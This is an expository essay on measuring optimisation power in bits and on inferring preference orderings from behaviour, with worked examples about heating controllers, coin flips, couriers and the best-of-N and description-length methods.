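# Measuring optimisation power and inferring preferences from behaviour

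## What optimisation power measures and what must be specified first

Optimisation power is a numerical measure of how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. The process can be a person planning a journey, a chess program, a car factory, or natural selection, which has no plan or mind. The usual form of the idea comes from two blog posts by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

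The idea behind optimisation power is that a good result counts only to the extent that it would have been rare otherwise. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a car. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave it broken. The Corolla is not the best possible car, since some designs would be faster or safer, but its designers still hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements.

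A smaller example is a controller that runs the heating in a house. At seven on a winter morning, the living room is at 20 degrees, as the family likes it. How strongly the controller optimised depends on what would have happened without it, which its wiring diagram doesn't show. If the night was warm and the room would have been at 20 degrees anyway, the controller did no optimisation worth counting, but if the pipes would otherwise have frozen, it did a good deal.

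### Outcomes, orderings, baselines

The outcomes are the possible end states, described as finely as the question needs. In the house, they could be the temperatures at seven, to the nearest degree. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better but does not measure how much better one is than another. The family's ordering might put 20 degrees at the top, with 19 and 21 tied just below. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of agents, an ordering must let one compare any two outcomes, and it must be transitive: if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. Some natural processes are not transitive. For example, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and Yudkowsky declines to call such a cycle optimisation. The word "preference" does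 not imply feelings here, since Dovetail count even a ball rolling downhill as optimising.

The baseline distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the process were absent or acted at random. With the boiler off in January, the living room temperature might be anywhere from 6 to 14 degrees, most often near 10.

A process's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a boiler controller's policy might be "below 19 degrees, switch the boiler on". If a worn relay sticks one time in ten, the policy switches the boiler on with probability 0.9 in that situation. The input distribution describes how often the process encounters each starting state, task or environment. A controller in Bergen encounters more cold nights than one in Seville, even if both follow the same policy.

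The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the probability. Three heads in a row from a fair coin has a one-in-eight chance, so it counts for 3 bits. Twenty bits is about one in a million. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw improbabilities soon become unmanageable. For example, it would take far more than a trillion reshuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

### The formula

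Write P₀ for the baseline distribution and x for the outcome that the process brought about. Then

OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x).

The optimisation power of outcome x is the number of times you must halve 1 to reach the total baseline probability of all outcomes ranked at least as high as x.

Yudkowsky describes the quantity both as the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the achieved one and as the improbability of doing so well "in the absence of optimization". These descriptions agree when all outcomes are equally likely without optimisation, but can differ otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of the proposals, includes these baseline probabilities in the formula even where outcomes could simply be counted, because the result can then be read as the default probability of doing at least as well. This is the better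 choice because counting implicitly assumes that all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose there are eight outcomes, X0 to X7, ranked from worst to best, and suppose that without the process each would be equally likely.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | all eight | 1 | 0 bits |
| X4 | X4, X5, X6, X7 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
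| X6 | X6, X7 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| X7 | X7 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The best outcome scores 3 bits, so no process can score higher in this setting, however capable it is. The worst outcome scores zero, so a process that makes things worse never gets a negative score. Picking among the eight outcomes at random scores about 1.09 bits on average, so a single result worth a bit or two is poor evidence of optimisation.

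Judging whether an outcome is evidence of an optimiser requires the probability of that outcome both with and without one. The formula for optimisation power gives only the probability of a whole range of outcomes without an optimiser. Yudkowsky interprets the number of bits as how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed no optimiser was present, and he infers that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of optimisers. A reader correctly objected in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* that this inference is too quick. If we knew that any optimiser nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

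An ordering of outcomes is also not enough when a process produces gambles. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action with several possible results by averaging the bits over their probabilities. An action that gives X4 half the time and X7 the other half therefore gets 2 bits, the same as an action that gives X6 for certain. The ordering doesn't determine whether the gamble is as good as the certain X6. A utility function does, because the numbers it assigns to outcomes also determine choices between gambles. If the utilities run from 0 for X0 to 7 for X7, the gamble is worth 5.5 on average and the certain X6 is worth 6, so X6 is better. If the utility of X7 is 10 instead, the gamble is worth 7 and is better, although the ordering is the same. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any of these choices, so only the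 ratios between differences in utility carry information. Measures based on utilities try to use that information, but they have other problems.

Optimisation power also does not measure effort. Another comment, on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, imagines two buttons, one that delivers the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he distinguishes intelligence from optimisation power and suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By these measures, natural selection has high optimisation power but fairly low intelligence, because it has produced butterflies, which no engineer can, but needed an ecosystem of millions of species to do it.

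Other writers define optimisation power differently. Dovetail's *Optimization* uses it to mean optimisation per unit of time, as power in physics means energy per unit of time. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), optimising power is an input rather than a result. An optimiser takes the optimising power k, a value function and an initial distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 nothing changes, and as k grows, probability concentrates on high-value states. Even this definition requires a target and a starting distribution. It is safest to reserve the term for Yudkowsky's quantity and use different names for the others.

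Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can compute the number exactly for most real problems. He offers it as a standard for rougher methods to approximate, much as exact Bayesian updating is. The toy example of eight outcomes is still useful because one can change a single ingredient and see the effect.

### Two dependences that look alike

Suppose X0 to X7 are now bands of temperature in the living room, from freezing to just right, and the controller brings the room to X6. If all eight bands were equally likely without the controller, this result counts as 2 bits. The family then learns that heat leaks through the wall from the neighbours, so the room would have ended in X6 or X7 half the time without the controller. The same result now counts as only 1 bit. The controller, the weather and the final temperature are the same, but the family has revised the baseline, which is its account of what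 would have happened without the controller.

With the equal-chance baseline restored, average optimisation power still depends on the mix of nights. On mild nights the controller reaches X7, for 3 bits. On bitter nights the boiler cannot heat the room beyond X4, for 1 bit. If half the nights are mild, the average is 2 bits; if nine in ten are mild, it is 2.8; if nine in ten are bitter, it is 1.2. The controller's policy and the baseline are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the input distribution.

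These two are easily confused because the same fact about the world often changes both. A bitterly cold night is a harder situation for the controller, and it also makes the unheated room colder. Suppose that on such nights the room would reach X4 or better only one time in sixteen without heating. Then X4 is worth 4 bits, and the controller scores higher on the cold night despite the worse result. The reader with the two buttons is right that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but moving a hungry person from one to the other changes both the person's situation and the chance of a taco by default. Anyone who reports a change in the score should say which of the two caused it.

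"Without the process" is harder to define than the house example suggests. Alex Altair, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), asks whether it means that the matter making up the process is gone, that the matter is present but idle, or that the process never existed. Choosing between these is awkward when the process is a forest fire or evolution.

### A measure that belongs to the process

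Philosophers distinguish intrinsic properties, which a thing has purely because of how it is, from extrinsic properties, which it has because of how it interacts with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight as an example of an extrinsic one. An intrinsic measure of optimisation would, like mass, depend only on the process itself, whatever ordering, baseline or input distribution an observer chose.

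Optimisation power as Yudkowsky defines it depends on the chosen baseline and ordering, so it is not intrinsic. The change of baseline above halved it, and a change of ordering can reduce it more. If a lodger likes the cold and ranks the eight bands in reverse, X6 becomes the second-worst outcome. Seven of the eight bands are then at least as good, so the controller's 2 bits fall to 0.19 under the equal-chance baseline. Yudkowsky himself raises the case of a coin flipped thirty times. The result looks random, but it is hard to know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. Under an ordering that puts the sequence alone at the top, the flips count as 30 bits of optimisation, and one can write such an ordering for any sequence after the fact.

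Optimisation power is objective once the ordering and baseline are stated, just as an object's weight is objective once we say whether it is measured on the Earth or the Moon. But there is no reason why everyone should choose the same ordering and baseline.

Recent work on related ideas suggests that even a cleverer measure of optimisation power would depend on choices made beforehand. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is relative to a set of prior commitments: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take a similar view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Goal-directedness is roughly how much better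 one predicts a policy by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random, and they argue that this figure shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

These arguments concern agency and goal-directedness, and they do not automatically apply to optimisation power. Abel and colleagues say that their case is philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come. They also allow that some principle might select the right commitments, perhaps by how well each set predicts or explains. If someone found a convincing principle of this kind, observers who now disagree would have to converge, and the resulting measure would differ little in practice from an intrinsic one. The first question, whether an intrinsic measure of optimisation exists, therefore remains open.

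The second concerns the preference ordering, which everything so far has taken as given. Someone who watches an animal, a market or a machine usually has only its behaviour to go on. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer the ordering, estimating the optimisation power from that ordering, and then testing both on outcomes not yet seen. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Optimization* that unless one limits the preferences under consideration, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences", though he added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth describing as optimisers have preferences that outlast people's observations of them, and that this gives an observer enough to start from.

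A controller that always leaves the room at X4 shows why the reply may not suffice. It may be pursuing warmth weakly, which counts as 1 bit of optimisation, or aiming for X4 and hitting it perfectly, which counts as 3. The record of temperatures fits both accounts, even if the controller's preferences are stable. With an intrinsic measure, one might hope to establish first how strongly the controller optimises and then look for the goal that matches. If there is no such measure, the strength and the goal must be inferred together from the same evidence, and it is unclear whether any amount of behaviour can reveal what a process prefers.

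## Choosing the possible outcomes and the baseline

Suppose a program must print a whole number, zero or above, and smaller numbers rank higher. It prints 0. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong based this example on a complaint by Tim Tyler, an early critic of Yudkowsky's measure. If the printer has room for ten digits, it could print any of 10¹⁰ numbers. If these are treated as equally likely, 0 scores log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. If the printer has room for twenty digits, 0 scores about 66 bits. The program is the same and its task is no harder, but the score rises because the extra digits add many worse numbers that it could have printed.

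### Counting outcomes or weighting them

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of the trick. If the list puts "the laws of physics hold" at the top and adds a huge number of ways they might break, everything that exists scores as a superb optimiser. This happens because the score counts outcomes without weighting them by their baseline probability. Nobody believes that the laws of physics would break if some process were absent, so those outcomes should get almost no baseline probability, and with that weighting the score falls to almost zero.

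Weighting by probability also keeps the score from depending on how the outcomes are divided. In the house with eight equally likely bands of temperature, X6 scored 2 bits. Suppose the family lumps the four coldest bands together as "too cold". Five outcomes remain, two of them at least as good as X6, so the score by counting drops to 1.3 bits. The score weighted by probability stays at 2 bits if "too cold" keeps the four bands' combined probability of one half. *A universal score for optimizers* (levin, 2018) counts actions instead of outcomes. Its "C-score" depends on how rarely a bot that acts at random would do as well as the agent. Alex Mennen pointed out in a comment on the post that counting actions has the same weakness as counting outcomes, since merging a set of very similar actions into one changes the score.

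Counting outcomes doesn't work when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose an agent has to name a positive whole number, where bigger is better, and it names a million. Only finitely many numbers are worse, so the share that is at least as good is effectively 100% and the score is zero, as it would be for a trillion. A baseline probability distribution fixes this, but the score then depends almost entirely on the baseline. If the baseline chance of reaching n or more halves with each step up, a million scores 999,999 bits, but if that chance is 1/n, it scores about 20 bits.

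The program's score therefore depends on what the printer would print without it. If the printer would print random digits, 0 is ten billion times rarer on the twenty-digit machine, and the extra 33 bits are correct. If it would print 0 anyway, the program scores zero bits on either machine.

Repetition raises the same problem. In levin's example, an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and chooses 8. Three of the ten possible picks are at least as good, so the agent scores 1.7 bits. If it plays two rounds, with only the total counting, and picks 8 both times, it scores 2.7 bits, because 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 16 or more. Picking 8 in ten rounds scores 8.5 bits, although the agent has found nothing new since the first round. Vanessa Kosoy proposes drawing whole programs at random instead of separate picks. A program that always picks 9 has a fixed probability of being drawn,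 and it beats the agent over any number of rounds. If that probability is one in a thousand, the agent's score can never exceed 10 bits.

### The world without the process

The measure therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which is the hardest ingredient to define. Armstrong found it difficult to compare outcomes with and without an agent, because a complete description of a final state of the world includes the agent's presence or absence. A room at X6 with a controller on the wall is a different state from a room at X6 with a bare wall, and the baseline, strictly read, gives probability only to states without the controller. To say that the controller reached the same X6 that luck might have produced, we must describe the states coarsely enough to leave the controller out.

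Using a world without the agent as the baseline is easy in the house example, because the family looks only at the thermometer. This baseline fails for an agent that ranks its own survival first. Such an agent ranks every world in which it survives above every world without it, so the baseline probability of an equally good outcome is zero and the agent's score is infinite, however weakly it acts.

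In response to Altair's doubts about what "absent" means, a commenter suggested leaving the thing where it is and replacing its output with noise. For an AI that acts only through a network cable, the baseline gives every possible signal the same probability. For a person, the noise goes down the spinal cord, so someone with a nerve injury doesn't score lower merely because no signal would raise their arm. Economists do something similar when they compare a shopper's purchases with random ones.

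Altair was not convinced. A forest fire or a car factory has no obvious output channel, and giving every signal the same probability is a choice that needs a reason. Random signals are also not a neutral baseline, because they would make a car swerve about the road, while a car with no driver stays still. A driver who leaves the car parked all day therefore scores well when compared with random signals but scores nothing when compared with an empty seat. The commenter had a more workable idea for natural selection, which was to compare the real population with imaginary ones that had kept a random subset of the mutations that arose in it. But that baseline requires a list of mutations, and a forest fire has nothing comparable.

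Abram Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, raises a more general problem using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, but not any of the turns they will take. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction, but Yudkowsky actually expects the car to reach the airport whichever way it turns next, because his friend is steering it there. To get the baseline, he must ignore the friend's purpose while holding everything else fixed, including the roads and the traffic. He can do that only if he has already distinguished the agent from its surroundings. Demski concludes that the measure is an "after-the-fact sanity check" for agents and can't be used to locate them.

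One reader replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the friend's place. Demski agreed that this often works, but doubted that anyone could formalise it satisfactorily without a separate way to detect agents. He seems to be right, which means the measure can't be used to search for unknown optimisers. This limitation matters much less when the process already has a clear boundary, as a controller mounted on a wall does.

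Some approaches avoid removing the agent. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) considers the whole system and counts it as optimising if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances. Demski objects that this definition suits a continuing goal, such as being president, better than one with a set date, such as becoming president in 2030, and that it depends on disturbances that may never happen.

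Demski's own proposal keeps the observer's actual beliefs as the baseline, so she doesn't have to forget anything. Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would choose the same thing for the sake of that goal. The passenger who has no idea which way to go, and who would turn left after seeing the friend turn left, regards the friend as an agent in this sense. The basic test gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits, and the result depends on who is judging. A strong chess player wouldn't copy a child's moves, so by this test she doesn't see the child as an agent playing to win. To fix this, Demski has her judge from a deliberately weaker point of view.

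### What the observer knows

Yudkowsky's measure also seems to depend on who is judging. Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, found it strange that learning more about how an agent works should make it less of an optimiser. Someone who wrote a search algorithm knows what it will find, so the result doesn't surprise them. "If you know everything," he wrote, "then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" Altair replied that the surprise is hypothetical. The measure is how surprised one would be by the outcome if one assumed that no optimiser was present, whatever one actually believes.

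We can test both claims on a room-tidying robot from the same discussion. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048, so a tidy room scores 11 bits. If the owner reads the robot's source code and becomes certain that it will tidy the room, the score is still 11 bits, because 1/2048 is the probability without the robot. Altair is right on this point. But if the owner learns instead that a cleaner comes every other day, the probability of a tidy room without the robot rises to about 1/2, and the score falls to about 1 bit, just as the controller's did when heat leaked in from the neighbours.

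Taken to its limit, this brings back Baker's worry in another form. Someone who knew everything about a deterministic world would know how the room would have looked without the robot. If it would have been tidy, the robot scores zero, and if it would have been untidy, the tidy room had a baseline probability of zero and the robot's score is infinite. Scores between these extremes, such as 2 bits or 11 bits, are possible in such a world only for observers who are partly ignorant or who set aside part of what they know.

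Another proposal in the discussion is to use a controlled experiment instead of beliefs. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up the same way and records what happens without it. The baseline is then a frequency that anyone can check, but it still depends on a choice about what counts as "the same way". If every run starts from exactly the same state of a deterministic world, every run without the robot has the same outcome, and the score is again zero or infinite. To get a frequency of 1 in 2048, the experimenter has to choose something to vary between runs, perhaps the day of the week or whether the cleaner has a key.

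Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) acknowledges that the score depends on the baseline. Its example is a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from a distant planet. The baseline could treat the rocket as equally likely to be anywhere in the space that contains both planets. It could also include only the outcomes that release the same energy from the fuel, or only the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes. Each restriction that cut the possible outcomes a thousandfold but kept the target would lower the score by about 10 bits. Altair concludes that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimisation, and that the choice depends on what one wants to measure it against.

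### From improbability to evidence

Even with an agreed baseline, a small probability is not by itself evidence for an optimiser. The evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of exactly what happened if there was an optimiser, divided by its probability if there was none. Optimisation power leaves out the first probability. The commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* who imagined that every optimiser reaches at least 100 bits compared relying on optimisation power to the fallacy behind p-values, which give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In his example, the 10-bit outcome has a likelihood ratio of zero, which rules out an optimiser.

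Milder versions are common. Suppose that a working controller brings the living room to X7 on 90 per cent of nights and to X6 on 5 per cent, and that without it all eight bands are equally likely. Finding the room at X7 favours a working controller by 0.9 to 0.125, or about 7 to 1. Finding it at X6 is evidence against a working controller, by 0.125 to 0.05, or 5 to 2, even though X6 scores 2 bits. The commenter allowed that inferring an optimiser from many bits might work if an optimiser were equally likely to reach any number of bits. Anyone who relies on this strong assumption should state it.

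A result can score highly even if no optimiser produced it. Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits under an ordering that puts heads first, not counting the bits needed to state that ordering. A mind that controlled the coin and wanted heads would make the result certain, but so would a coin with two heads. Either explanation makes the result about a billion times more likely than a fair coin does, so the flips give no evidence for one over the other. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* gives the example of a cap on a bottle of water, which drastically reduces the number of places the water can go, though few people would call it an optimiser.

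### The best of N draws

A reader of Armstrong's criticisms proposed a measure that supplies the missing term of the ratio. The measure is the value of N that makes the observed outcome most likely, assuming the process drew N outcomes at random from the baseline and kept the best.

Let the outcomes form a continuous range, and let q be the quantile of the observed one, the share of baseline probability that lies below it. All N draws fall at or below that point with probability q^N. The likelihood that the best of them lands exactly there is the rate at which this probability grows with q:

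L(N) = N·q^(N−1).

Its logarithm is ln N + (N−1) ln q. Differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives 1/N + ln q = 0, so the best estimate is

N = −1/ln q.

An outcome at q = 0.999 gives an N of about 1,000 and an optimisation power of about 10 bits. The two measures nearly agree, since 10 bits corresponds to 1 in 1,024. This is because −ln q is almost equal to 1 − q when q is close to 1. The measures differ for bad outcomes. At q = 0.1, N is 0.43, less than a single draw, which indicates a result worse than one would expect from chance, but optimisation power is still slightly positive, at 0.15 bits.

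Every N now has a likelihood. A single draw, which amounts to no optimisation, has a likelihood of 1 at any q. At q = 0.999, the best of 1,000 draws has a likelihood of 368. So the outcome favours even the best-fitting optimiser over a single draw by only 368 to 1, rather than the 1,000 to 1 one might infer from the tail probability. The best of a million draws has a likelihood of practically zero, because such a process would almost never do so badly. The calculation thus reproduces the case of the 100-bit optimisers with ordinary numbers. A single outcome also doesn't narrow N down much, because the best of 300 draws and the best of 2,500 both have more than half the likelihood of the best of 1,000.

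Observing several outcomes narrows the range. With m outcomes, the estimate is −m divided by the sum of their ln q values. Results at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give an estimate of about 26 draws, whereas their average optimisation power, 6.6 bits, corresponds to a chance of 1 in 100. The best-of-N measure gives more weight to the weakest result, because a process that kept the best of 100 draws would seldom produce a result as low as 0.9.

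It does not fix the printer example, though. When an outcome is the best on a finite list, increasing the number of draws, N, always makes it more likely, so no finite N fits best. The estimate for the program that prints 0 is therefore infinite whether there are ten digits or twenty.

### Power and effort

N does not count anything the process did. The program that prints 0 need not draw or compare any numbers. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) quotes a definition that gives 19.9 bits to a solution that takes a million random tries to match, and he asks what exactly a random try is. A commenter on it described two tasks with the same chance of random success. The first is to find a number y such that x + y = z, given x and z. The second is to find truth values y that give a logical formula x the value z, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly.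 If exactly one y in a million works in each task, both solutions score 19.9 bits, even though the first takes only one subtraction.

Yudkowsky faced a similar case in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, which compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two adjacent bits may differ. In the second, the bits must play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Far more strings solve the second, so it counts as fewer, yet writing a song is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person immediately sees the short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who guessed at random and was told only whether each guess was right.

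A lot of work can also score few bits. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell around the sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone. This scores at most about 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to land heads half the time anyway.

A time limit makes the score depend partly on how much effort the search takes. Tyler had complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, gets the maximum score. The reply in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* was that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, so an AI that spends its only year searching and produces nothing scores zero. This is a fair answer for a particular machine, but it means that an algorithm has no score of its own, because the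 same search program can score zero if given ten minutes and the maximum if given ten years.

In practice, the most informative baseline may be a simpler method rather than pure noise. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2025) compares elaborate systems that use language models to search for better programs, including AlphaEvolve and its open-source rival ShinkaEvolve, with simpler methods that also use a language model. These either sample programs from the model independently or run a plain random search in sequence. On nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, the sequential method matched AlphaEvolve on four and, with similar resources, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven. Any program that runs at all would score an enormous number of bits against a baseline of random character strings, but the elaborate search often added little over random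 draws from a language model. The paper suggests that some of the improvement may have come from the people who formulated the problems.

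## Choosing the preference ordering

The choice of ordering can change the score a great deal, even when everyone agrees on the outcomes and the baseline. For bringing the living room to X6, the heating controller scores 2 bits under the family's ordering and 0.19 bits under that of the lodger who likes the cold. It would score 3 bits under the ordering of a guest who wanted exactly X6. All three scores are correctly calculated from the same thermometer reading and baseline.

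### Averaging over every ranking

One might try to be fair to everybody by averaging the score over all possible rankings. Take N equally likely outcomes and every strict ranking of them, meaning every ranking without ties. There are N! of these, or 40,320 for eight outcomes. Any particular outcome comes first in one ranking out of N, second in one out of N, and so on down to last. When it comes k-th, k of the N outcomes are at least as good, so it scores log₂ N − log₂ k. Its average score is therefore

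log₂ N − (1/N)(log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + … + log₂ N) = log₂ N − (1/N) log₂ N!

For eight outcomes, the average is 3 − 15.30/8, or 1.09 bits. Picking an outcome at random under one fixed ranking also averages 1.09 bits, because in both cases the outcome is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking.

The formula doesn't depend on which outcome the process reached. X7, X0 and any gamble between them all average 1.09 bits. A controller that heats the room perfectly gets the same average score as one that freezes the pipes. So with no restriction on the ordering, no process is stronger than another. This resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem.

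An uneven baseline breaks the tie, but not usefully, because the average then rewards a process for producing any unlikely outcome. Suppose there are two outcomes, with baseline probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The likely one scores 0.15 bits in the ranking that puts it first and zero in the other, for an average of 0.08 bits. The unlikely one averages 1.66 bits. By this measure, a controller that burned the house down would get a very high score.

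Real preferences differ from a random ranking of outcomes because they ignore almost every detail of the world. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, that uncertainty must move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so by any ordinary ranking the world has improved. But someone who ranked the four combinations of switch and photon at random would gain nothing on average, because two combinations are possible both before and after the operation. Yudkowsky calls such preferences "maxentropy preferences" and concludes that optimisation would be futile for anyone who had them.

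### Orderings written after the event

Choosing the ordering after the event causes the opposite problem, because any process can then get the top score, as the thirty coin flips did once their own sequence was ranked first. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) points out that this is worse in continuous systems, where any exact state has a baseline probability of zero, so the score becomes infinite. Utility functions raise the same problem, which is Hanson's worry about unlimited preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour fits a coherent agent, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

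In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail do not consider such trivial targets a serious threat, though they expect a good definition to deal with them. Ruling out strange orderings in advance would not work because, as Altair notes, someone could write an algorithm to pursue any ordering. A measure should therefore allow for all of them.

His answer comes from probability theory. A fair coin is as likely to give 20 heads as any other sequence of 20 flips, with a chance of 1 in 1,048,576, yet 20 heads would persuade almost anyone that the coin is not fair. Suppose the prior probability is 0.999 for a fair coin and 0.0001 for a coin that always lands heads, with the rest left for other biases. After 20 heads, the always-heads coin is about 105 times as probable as the fair one.

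Now suppose the flips give a jumbled sequence. A coin could be rigged to produce exactly that sequence, but there are 1,048,576 such coins, one for each possible sequence. If they share the 0.0001 prior equally, the odds remain 9,990 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, as they were before the first flip. The matching coin gains 20 bits of evidence by predicting the sequence perfectly, but this only offsets the 20 bits it lost when the prior was divided among all the rigged coins. An ordering tailored to a jumbled outcome fails for the same reason.

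### Paying for the ordering in bits

Yudkowsky's remedy borrows from the principle of minimum message length, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained. The sender first states what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then describes what happened. Assuming a mind is worthwhile only if the whole message is shorter than one that describes the same events without a mind.

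With eight equally likely outcomes, reporting which one occurred takes 3 bits, and so does naming one of them as the target. A single observation can score at most 3 bits, so the bits needed to name the target cancel the whole score. Specifying a complete strict ranking takes far more, log₂ 40,320 or 15.3 bits. The score also cancels for the thirty coin flips that some mind might have wanted, because naming the sequence takes 30 bits and the sequence scores 30.

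Subtracting an ordering's description length from its score provably limits how much people can gain by fitting orderings to results. Suppose a code fixed in advance gives each ordering a description in bits, and no description is the beginning of another. Under any one ordering, the baseline probability of scoring s bits or more is at most 2^(−s). An ordering with a description of L bits therefore scores at least L + k bits with probability at most 2^(−L−k). Summed over all the orderings, these probabilities come to at most 2^(−k), because the terms 2^(−L) in such a code never add up to more than 1. So with no optimiser present, even someone who picks the highest-scoring ordering after seeing the outcome has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 10 bits or more left after the subtraction. If "more heads is better" takes 10 bits to state, thirty heads leave 20 bits, which would happen by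 chance at most about once in a million tries. This is still a tail probability, so it doesn't show that an optimiser is the best explanation.

The guarantee fails if one chooses the code after seeing the result, since a suitable code could give any jumbled sequence a one-letter name. Altair chooses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. This detects patterns that people easily miss. For example, a run of heads and tails might look random but match the binary digits of pi.

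Changing the programming language changes these lengths by no more than a fixed constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This hardly matters for a long record, but a translator can easily take more than thirty bits, so for thirty flips the choice of language may determine the conclusion. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice people have to use a cruder code and state which one they chose.

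Altair gives a reason to expect real goals to have short descriptions. A process that stores its preference ordering is part of the world whose states it ranks, so the stored ordering must be much smaller than a full description of one of those states. This is a good argument about controllers and people, but it doesn't apply to natural selection, which stores no ordering.

In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair suggests that a system is objectively being optimised when the Kolmogorov complexity of its state falls. An ice cube, for example, has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water. People would not have to choose an ordering, because this measure would make the choice for them by ranking simple states above complicated ones. Under that ordering, a boiler that thaws a frozen pipe would make things worse, and so would a novelist who fills a blank page. Altair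 said that he was still working through the mathematics.

### One goal, many situations

Naming a target can shorten a description of behaviour, but only if the description covers many observations. Suppose a courier sets out each morning from a different address, has eight roads to choose from, and takes the one that leads to the depot. Reporting the road without any hypothesis takes 3 bits a morning. A table that lists the right road for each address also takes 3 bits a row, so it saves nothing, however long it gets. The goal, "reach the depot", and the planning rule that works out a road from the goal need stating only once. If the goal takes 20 bits and the rule takes 280, this description is as long as the road-by-road report after 100 mornings and 2,700 bits shorter after 1,000.

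Mistaken predictions reduce the saving. Suppose the courier takes the predicted road on 90 per cent of mornings and one of the other seven at random on the rest. Reporting the exceptions takes about 0.75 bits a morning on average, so the description saves 2.25 bits a morning instead of 3 and first yields a net saving on the 134th morning. Stating the error rate takes a few more bits. Yudkowsky wants the better predictions to save more bits than the description, the exceptions and the error rate use together.

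The planning rule may need a good deal of knowledge that is easy to overlook when measuring the rule's length. To choose a road from an address, the rule needs a map. If the map only lists which road leads to the depot from each address, it repeats the table, and the description is no shorter. An ordinary map works for any destination, so if the depot moves, the observer needs to change only the goal, whereas every row of the table might need replacing. If the observer already has a map for other purposes, using it adds nothing to the description's length. Even then, the shortest pairing of a goal with a planning rule need not be the true one.

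A process that can respond to long histories cannot be a lookup table. If a machine sees one of eight things at each of 100 steps, there are 8¹⁰⁰ possible histories, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical device could store a separate action for each, so anything that responds to all of them must follow a much shorter rule, though that rule need not involve a goal.

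### When a mechanical description is better

A coin that always lands heads shows why. The description "the coin always lands heads" predicts every flip as well as "the coin wants to land heads and always gets what it wants", and it is shorter. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition to his remedy, that there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. He expects the goal to be the better description when people can disturb a system in ways that make its next steps unpredictable but leave its final outcome predictable. This is true of the courier but not of the coin. If the courier's usual road is closed, an observer may not know which way the courier will go, but can still expect the courier to reach the depot.

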